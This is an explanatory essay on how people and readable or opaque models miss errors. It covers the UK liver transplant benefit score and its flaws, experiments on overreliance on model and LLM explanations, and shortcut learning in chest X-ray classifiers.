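Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. Now, when a liver becomes available, software calculates a score for each compatible patient on the national list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, defines the score as

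$$\text{TBS} = M_2 - M_1$$

M₁ is how much of the next five years the patient can expect to live without a transplant, and M₂ is the same figure if they receive this liver. The models use seven facts about the donor and 21 about the patient, such as age, type of disease and blood test results.

Both figures come from Cox regression, a standard method for modelling survival:

$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots)}, \qquad M = \int_0^5 S(t)\,dt$$

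S₀(t) is the baseline curve, the share of average patients still alive after t years. The exponent is the patient's risk relative to the average. If 80% of average patients survive the first year, 64% (0.8²) of patients at twice the risk do. The area under the patient's curve up to year five is the number of years the patient is expected to live in that period.

Anyone with the coefficients and the baseline curves could calculate a score by hand. But in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the score "more of a black box" than the short severity formula it replaced, because neither doctors nor patients can work through 28 variables in their heads.

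### What the five-year limit leaves out

Two invented patients illustrate the effect of stopping the calculation at five years. The lifetime figures without a transplant assume a constant risk of death, and those with a transplant are plausible guesses.

| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived out of the next 5, no transplant | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Years lived out of the next 5, with transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
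| **Score** | **0.5** | **2.0** |
| Remaining years of life, no transplant | 11 | 3 |
| Remaining years of life, with transplant | 35 | 15 |
| **Lifetime gain in years** | **24** | **12** |

The woman would gain twice as many years as the man, but her score is a quarter of his. Nearly all her gain comes after year five, and the formula counts only the first five years.

M₂ is 4.5 for both patients because about 85% of recipients survive five years, whatever their age. Narayanan and colleagues point out that M₂ is much the same for most groups of patients, so the score is roughly 4.5 minus M₁. In practice the score mostly measures need, although its designers promoted it as an improvement because it also accounted for survival after the operation.

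The designers chose five years because their data did not cover longer periods. Even five years was difficult for M₁. Most patients receive a transplant, die or leave the list within two years, so few records show what happens to people who wait longer. Doctors had also tended to transplant the sickest patients first, which made waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians tried to correct for this by giving more weight to patients who resembled those who had received transplants.

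Whether the five-year limit is a mistake depends on what the score is for. The web page for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives two aims: more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The limit suits the second aim because it favours people who will soon die without a transplant, but it suits the first badly. Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the target variable and what the designers wanted to predict. Using cost to measure medical need is a similar mismatch, except that here the target is the right quantity, cut off at five years.

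The lifetime figures also make the score look worse than it is. They compare a transplant now with no transplant ever, but the woman could probably wait for another liver, while the man might not live long enough. If both eventually receive one, treating him first may save two lives instead of one. This holds only if she gets a liver while she is still fit for surgery. Nigel Heaton, a liver transplant surgeon, told BBC News that his younger patients deteriorate on the list, which lowers their chances of a successful operation, and that some die waiting.

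A patient group had raised the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme began. In feedback that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group warned that "capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that children and small adults had national priority for small livers, while young adults had to compete with all other adults, and that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why nobody acted on this feedback. They note that a 2024 paper by the developers lists the five-year limit among the score's limitations but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

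### Why cancer appeared to lengthen survival

Attia, Rowe and colleagues found the other problem by testing the score on simulated patients (*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, 2023). They started with patients who had only chronic liver disease, added a tumour to each and compared the predictions. A tumour should not improve anyone's chances of surviving without a transplant, but in the median case a small one multiplied predicted survival by 2.08 and a large one by 1.49. Higher predicted survival without a transplant (M₁) lowers the score, so adding cancer made a patient less likely to be offered a liver.

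Real patients had the same problem. In the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got a liver through the score. They were also 58% more likely than patients with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

The score had no coefficient for having cancer because the statisticians had fitted separate models to patients with and without it. A diagnosis moved a patient from one formula to the other. The coefficients for the size and number of tumours only compare cancer patients with each other.

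Suppose baseline two-year survival is 60% for patients without cancer and 80% for those with it. A woman without cancer whose risk is 1.5 times the average in the first formula has a predicted survival of 0.6^1.5, or 46%. If she then develops a tumour and her risk is 1.8 times the average in the second formula, her predicted survival rises to 0.8^1.8, or 67%. The tumour raised her relative risk, as it should, but switching to a higher baseline more than cancelled the effect. This makes the error harder to spot than the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, which was a single term with an implausible sign.

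Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or otherwise healthier. NHS Blood and Transplant's figures show that they were older, with a median age of 58 compared with 53 for the others, but had much better liver function. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, was 21, compared with 57 for the others. Only 4% of the cancer patients were in hospital when they joined the list, compared with 17% of the others. The cancer model therefore had little data on people with both a tumour and a failing liver.

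The models included the year in which a patient joined the list, which made things worse because the software was set to treat every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data, 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for those with it. The companion results paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), reports a simulation of a year of offers. Changing only the joining year assigned to cancer patients, from 2009 to 2011, raised the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 26 to 104, out of roughly 550.

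### The 2022 revision and who lost priority

The statisticians tested 14 versions of the score by replaying the allocation of livers in 2018/19. For each version, they worked out which of the 1,194 patients on the list would have received the 559 livers that became available from brain-dead donors. A replay shows who gains and who loses across the whole list, whereas Attia and colleagues' method can expose an absurd prediction for one patient. Both methods work on opaque models too. But a replay cannot show how long patients would have lived under a different allocation, so the statisticians had to estimate the life-years with one of their own survival models.

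The version they recommended took effect in October 2022. It used data up to 2016 instead of 2012, assigned new patients to the latest group of years and dropped variables that were not statistically significant. The most important change was to the baseline curves for survival without a transplant. The statisticians built these from published studies of similar patients instead of estimating them from the limited waiting-list data.

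In the replay, cancer patients, who made up 21% of the list, ranked first for 15% of livers, compared with 5% under the old formula. Expected deaths and removals hardly changed, from 49 to 48, but estimated life-years fell by about 5%, from 4,086 to 3,886.

The revision also moved livers towards older patients. This table gives the share of listed patients in each age group who received a liver in 2018/19, and the share who would have done so under the new version:

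| Age | Actual transplants | Replay of the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 55% | 63% |

The working group noticed the shift and accepted it as a result of fairer access for cancer patients, who are older on average. That explanation is reasonable, but the new version kept the five-year limit, so it did nothing to offset the loss for younger patients. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the revision's effect, because the replay always gave the liver to the top-ranked patient, whereas in practice it often went to someone else, for example after a centre had declined it.

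In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant made a smaller correction, recorded in its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. It set one factor in the non-cancer models, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero. Officials were editing a single term of a readable model in live use, as Caruana and colleagues had proposed for pneumonia. Editing a single term could not have fixed the cancer problem, because it lay in the relation between two formulas.

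### What Sarah Meredith was told

Sarah Meredith, who has cystic fibrosis and a rare liver complication, joined the waiting list in July 2021. She moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital, and two years later, aged 31, she was still waiting. The Financial Times told her story in November 2023, and Narayanan and colleagues summarise it. Meredith learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors lacked basic knowledge of it, no doctor could override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the National Health Service to explain the score, it repeatedly told her that she would not understand.

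Meredith then found a public web calculator built by the team of Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist and one of Attia's co-authors. Users can enter a patient's details and see how the score changes with age, which is how she discovered how much her age counted against her. She could use the calculator without understanding Cox regression, so the excuse she had been given was poor.

The formula itself might have misled her. In the original non-cancer model, the hazard ratio listed for age is 0.85. A ratio below 1 normally means a lower risk of death, so on its own this one suggests that older patients survive longer without a transplant, the opposite of how the full score treats age. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper warns against interpreting a variable's hazard ratio alone when the variable also appears in interaction terms, which combine its effect with that of another variable.

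The calculator could show Meredith that a higher age raised the score, but not why. A user can change the age entered but not the five-year limit, which is part of the definition of the output. Narayanan and colleagues observe that public information about the scheme emphasised the list of inputs, although the target variable often matters more for fairness. A patient who wanted to know why being young lowered her score had to read the definitions of M₁ and M₂ and think about what they left out, as the patient group had done in 2015.

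### The case for the score

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was wrong. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 had received them by other routes. These figures refute Trivedi's claim as he worded it, but judging whether young adults had a fair chance would require comparing them with the number of equally ill young people on the list.

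Waiting times suggest that younger patients are at a disadvantage. Before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News. But a longer wait does not necessarily mean greater danger, and the scheme's defenders put more weight on deaths. Olive McGowan, chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the priority must be to prevent deaths on the waiting list.

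The early results were good on that measure. Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. The longer record is less clear. In the three years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since the scheme began, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, although the pandemic disrupted some of those years.

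It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the scheme replaced regional allocation with a national list at the same time. Very sick patients in badly served regions could have gained under almost any formula. Before the launch, Allen and colleagues simulated ranking by M₁ alone, by M₂ alone and by the difference between them, and chose the difference as the best. But if M₂ is nearly constant, ranking by need (M₁) alone should give almost the same order as ranking by the difference, so the simulation is weak evidence for the more complicated formula.

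Clinicians also defended the score in *The Lancet*. Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) answered the letter about cancer in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. They argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer returns, according to a reader's comment under Narayanan and colleagues' essay. The same reader mentions another letter, in which Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, a severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients.

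The point about stable livers helps explain why cancer patients as a group survive longer on the list. It does not explain why a tumour should improve the outlook of a patient whose liver function stays the same, which is what Attia and colleagues had tested. The working group that revised the score in 2022 had already conceded that cancer patients ranked too low. The two sides were also not far apart, as the group had included both Varuna Aluvihare, who signed the defence, and Ian Rowe, who signed the criticism.

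Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any adjustment in favour of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is true when the number of livers is fixed, and the 2022 revision is an example. The choice of five years also favoured one group and disadvantaged another, even if nobody intended it to.

### The review of 2025

A committee led by Doug Thorburn, who had also chaired the 2022 working group's parent body, reviewed the whole scheme in 2025. Seven patient organisations sent it a joint response in April, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked the committee to have the calculation independently peer reviewed, reconsider the weight given to age and take quality of life into account. The score counts only survival, so it gives no weight to patients' suffering while they wait. One patient, who had received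 a transplant at 27, wrote that they had planned suicide after a couple of years on the list.

The draft report went a long way towards the critics, to judge by PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. According to the charity, the committee recommended:

- a simpler score based on need, including quality of life
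- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- an appeals process, to start immediately
- a tool with which patients and others could calculate priority scores

The last two would have given Meredith much of what she lacked. Moving to a score based on need may change less than it seems, because the present score already measures mostly need. How the score treats age matters more. If the formula ignored age, a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old with the same disease and blood results would get similar values of M₁, and the younger patient would move up. The score would still not count the years after year five, so the committee's proposal would reduce younger patients' disadvantage without making lifetime benefit the target.

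PSC Support also complained that some changes to the scheme agreed earlier had waited more than five years to be implemented. In December 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) announced that the review was complete and that Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the scheme's scoring system.

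## An experiment on whether people notice a simple model's mistakes

People found most of the faults described so far by examining a whole model or counting its results, as when doctors spotted the asthma term. Readable models are also supposed to help in everyday use, when a doctor or caseworker sees one output and has to decide whether to believe it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 3,800 people with a model of apartment prices. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but in three of the four experiments, people who saw the model's workings were worse at correcting its biggest mistakes.

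### One formula, shown or hidden

The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Everyone saw apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side, with eight facts about each, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance to the subway. The simpler model used only two of these facts:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

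The other model kept these weights and added one for each of the remaining six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers almost always used apartments for which the two models gave the same price when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so that the groups differed only in how the screen presented the model.

Participants were randomly assigned to use either a two-input or an eight-input model, with its weights either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. The hidden models would have been understandable if shown, but participants couldn't have known that, because a hidden neural network would have looked the same on the screen.

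The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, learning the real price after each, and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the selling price. The first ten were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

### Simulating and following the model

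These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in estimating the selling price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
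| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at simulating the model, and those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst. Showing a formula is therefore not enough if it has too many terms to add up in one's head, as the UK liver score does.

Having a model improved people's estimates a good deal, but copying its predictions would have improved them more. The model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000, lower than any group's. People who saw the short formula did not stay closer to the model's predictions, although they said they were slightly more confident in those predictions.

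The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, measured this in another way. People first priced every apartment alone, and then saw the model and revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice":

$$\frac{|\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}|}{|\text{model's prediction} - \text{first estimate}|}$$

Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its prediction scores 1. The average was 0.64 for the two-input model with its formula shown and 0.60 for the eight-input model with its formula hidden. The researchers had committed in advance to testing this difference, and it was not significant. Their appendix does show an effect when both model sizes are combined, with people who saw a formula moving somewhat further towards the model. But the small difference in the first experiment was in the opposite direction, so there is no good evidence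 that showing a formula makes people follow good advice more.

### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The strangest apartment in the first experiment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-input formula gives

$$3 \times 350{,}000 + 726 \times 1{,}000 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

which the screen showed as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even if the bathrooms take up space that a buyer would want for a bedroom or a kitchen.

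The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but $1.5 million seems far too high. Three real one-bedroom apartments of 750 to 788 square feet in the study sold for $649,000, $849,000 and $1.17 million.

The average estimates in the four groups with a model were $1.25 million, $1.36 million, $1.38 million and $1.48 million, all higher than the average in the group without a model. People who saw a formula stayed significantly closer to the model's price than people who didn't.

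The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-input model predicted a price of $1.19 million, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. The groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction, but people who saw a formula ended up further from the true price. The group without a model came closest, even though the model had helped people estimate the prices of ordinary apartments.

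A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results. In the third experiment, where people priced all the apartments before encountering the model, the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared.

### Drawing attention to the odd input

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for these results. One is information overload, since people busy with the weights on the screen may not notice that the apartment is odd. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. People who saw the formula could work out that the model would predict a high price, and their guess of its prediction was still on the screen when they estimated the price themselves. People who couldn't see the formula often assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so their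 guesses were lower.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. For the odd apartments, half the participants also saw a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. The researchers added an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These were the average estimates:

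| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Formula shown, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Formula hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula shown, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Formula hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people again stayed closer to the bad prediction when they saw the formula, so anchoring on an earlier guess cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, showing the formula made no significant difference, which fits the idea that it had distracted people from the bedrooms.

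The test does not rule out another explanation. Someone who can see that three bathrooms account for $1,050,000 of the price may find the total more convincing because the formula gives a reason for it. The message could have weakened that effect too, since it hinted that the model might be wrong. Recording where people looked or asking them to think aloud might have separated the two explanations, but the researchers did neither. The message was also only a partial remedy, because people who saw it still valued the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, more than any of the three comparable apartments had sold for.

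### Lay people, doctors and caseworkers

The experiment provides strong evidence about lay people doing a short task. It randomly assigned people to groups, the prices were the same, and the main result appeared in three separate samples. But the evidence comes from very few odd apartments and one kind of model. Participants also received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for accuracy.

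Doctors and caseworkers know their field and have more reason to be careful, which should help them notice an odd case. But they may also have less time, and they may have come to trust the model after months of correct outputs. The experiment cannot show which of these matters more.

The experiment also tested a kind of mistake that is easy to spot, because the clue was on the screen and most adults know that a small apartment rarely has three bathrooms. A caseworker in Amsterdam could not have seen from one application that the training labels were skewed. If people miss something odd on the screen, we have little reason to expect them to catch a fault that can't be seen in any single case.

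The researchers used the model's readability to design the odd apartments. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, which would have been harder to discover with an opaque model. Unlike the participants, who were trying to price an apartment, the researchers were looking for a weakness in the model. A hospital that wants the benefit of a readable model may therefore need to assign someone to examine it, instead of relying on busy users to notice its mistakes.

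### Explanations of wrong answers

More recent experiments mostly concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlike a formula that computes the price, a language model's explanation is an argument for an answer and need not describe how the model reached it. But both raise the worry of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Researchers also call this automation bias, a term that applies to any automated system.

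Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers prepared with chatbots in 2024. This is how often people agreed with the AI:

| What came with the answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
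| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more whether the AI was right or wrong. Links reduced agreement with wrong answers, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. (People agreed more with the wrong answers even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still accepted the answer in 69.7% of responses when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

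Results for lay people vary with the type of explanation and the user. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations based on extracts from the evidence did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI was wrong and disagreed with a person's first choice. After a written explanation, people with no AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience.

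### Experts and wrong advice

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI rating. With wrong ratings, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

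Explanations did not solve this problem in a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations may not have caused this drop. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) more carefully attributes it to the biased predictions and says the explanations failed to prevent it.

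The best result in favour of explanations also comes from radiologists. Julian Senoner and colleagues gave some of them heat maps marking the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced an opaque model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* reports that radiologists with the maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those with the model's output alone, and better at telling when the model was right or wrong. The results may differ from those of the apartment experiment because a heat map directs a radiologist to a place on the image that she can judge for herself, whereas the apartment formula drew attention away from the bedrooms. Nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task.

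An explanation that experts can check may still mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and its cited sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong.

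In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their answer may have been more likely to see support for the AI's. Every physician saw sources, so the study did not test how many would have switched without them.

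Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed asking people for their own judgement before showing them a model, because doing so removed the harm from seeing the formula. The physicians in Chanda's study all recorded an answer first, but in 15 of those 23 cases they still abandoned a correct answer.

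## Chest X-ray classifiers and the patients they miss

A neural network can read chest X-rays well on average and still miss many of the patients who most need a diagnosis. In the best-known case, a network that seemed good at finding collapsed lungs did much worse on X-rays that did not show a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Heat maps, a common post-hoc explanation for image classifiers, have done little to help doctors notice such faults, and much larger training sets have not removed them.

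### What an average hides

Suppose a network is right about 95% of ordinary patients, who make up 99% of the total, and about 50% of the remaining 1%. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.99 \times 95\% + 0.01 \times 50\% = 94.55\%$$

If the network did equally well on everyone, its overall accuracy would be 95%. A test on 5,000 patients has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, so nobody could detect the difference from the overall accuracy. The test would include about 50 of the rare patients, and errors on half of them would stand out only if someone had recorded which patients were in the rare group.

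One label in a medical dataset can cover groups of patients who look different on an image, and the dataset often doesn't record which group each patient belongs to. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One network found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures in the test.

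### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A lung can collapse when air leaks into the space between it and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the collapsed lung may be only a faint line. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube is easy to see.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked all the collapsed lungs in the test set for a drain and found one in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

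Detection matters most in patients without a drain, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill within hours. A drain shows that doctors have already found and treated the collapse, so flagging it again doesn't help. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflects patients for whom the network's answer came too late to be useful.

The drain is a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not the reason for it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports a similar gap on another large dataset, where the AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Such a shortcut can also make a network less accurate for one sex. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traces much of the gap in how well collapsed lungs are detected in men and women to a difference in how often they had drains. When both had drains equally often, the gap was no longer significant.

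Reading through errors takes an expert's time and depends on what the expert notices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried a program that grouped the X-rays of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few, so the program had roughly found the problem without an expert's help. It found little on a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a general weakness of such searches. Training encourages a network to discard differences that are irrelevant to the label, so its internal features may not show them.

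### Networks that recognized the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. They then tested the network on new images from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana:

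| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The network did better on the pooled images than on either hospital's own because knowing which hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. In another 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital, a tie that counts as half a success. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of about 0.86.

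A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would probably not have helped, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

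To test whether such cues affected the diagnosis, Zech and colleagues built several sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the two hospitals' images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but fell to 0.641 on Indiana's. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia, although the Indiana figures are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases.

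Testing at a new hospital can expose this shortcut but may not expose a reliance on chest drains. Hospitals everywhere use drains, so a network that relies on them could do well on old X-rays from any hospital. Zech and colleagues warn that it might miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Imagine two networks that raise equally many false alarms. Network A looks for the edge of the lung and network B looks mainly for a drain. A test on 1,000 collapsed lungs might go like this:

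| Collapsed lungs found | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Of 800 with a drain | 640 (80%) | 760 (95%) |
| Of 200 without a drain | 160 (80%) | 40 (20%) |
| **Of all 1,000** | **800 (80%)** | **800 (80%)** |

In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, A would find 80% of collapsed lungs and B only 20%, even though A's overall score is no better than B's. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe this problem, called underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training selects for a good score, so if many networks reach the same score, something as arbitrary as the random starting values can determine which one the developer gets.

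Rudin's Rashomon set of equally accurate models can therefore contain dangerous models as well as readable ones. In a readable model, an expert might notice a large weight on "drain visible". An ordinary image network has neither a named input like this nor the named concepts of a concept bottleneck model. To find the same problem, someone has to think of separating out the patients without drains and then test the network on them.

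### What heat maps show

Researchers have found shortcuts using heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's output. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the maps often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image, which differed between the sources of the positive and negative X-rays. These researchers were looking for faults and knew that the images came from different sources.

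Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case in which users do not know what to look for. They planted cues in hand and knee X-rays, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, and trained networks to rely on them. Heat maps could confirm that a network relied on a visible tag if the user already suspected this and chose an image containing the tag. They did not reliably reveal an unknown cue, and they sometimes made a sound network appear to rely on one.

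Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. None of the explanations helped those who had not been warned about a cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure this and argues that some post-hoc methods may detect unknown cues after all.

The study of 457 clinicians mentioned in the previous section comes closer to practice. One of its deliberately biased models gave a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Biased predictions shown without heat maps lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding heat maps did not significantly reduce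 this loss, even though the evidence of the fault was on the screen, as in the apartment experiment.

A heat map often does not even contain such evidence. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* notes that these maps show a location but not why the network selected it. A chest drain sits in the same space as the leaked air, so a highlight there would look right to a doctor even if the network had detected only the drain.

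Many heat maps are also coarse. Zech and colleagues' maps had only 7 by 7 squares, so one square could cover part of a lung and any wires or tubes that crossed it. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* compared two heat-map methods on the same network. Both highlighted plausible areas of the lungs, but the finer one also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

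If a network misses a collapsed lung, a heat map has no correct finding to highlight. A patient sent home after such a mistake could not learn from the heat map that most of the collapsed lungs in the data already had drains. She would need a comparison of results with and without drains, like the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues produced.

### Larger training sets and newer models

Developers now pretrain image models on much larger collections and then adapt them to a task. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight such models, including one pretrained on 838,000 images and another on 15 million images with text from scientific articles. Among the smallest lung collapses, the two best models found 96.7% and 95.6% when a chest tube was in the image, but all eight did no better than guessing when there was no tube.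 Analyzing the smallest collapses separately makes it less likely that patients without a tube were simply harder cases.

These results come from training only a final layer on top of each pretrained model. Retraining the whole models raised sensitivity for small collapses without a tube to 72.0% for one model and 58.6% for another, which is still modest.

Much of the problem comes from the data used in this last step, in which 74% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with 11% of the others. A rule based only on whether a tube was present would have been right about 81% of the time, so training rewards this shortcut no matter how many images the model was trained on earlier.

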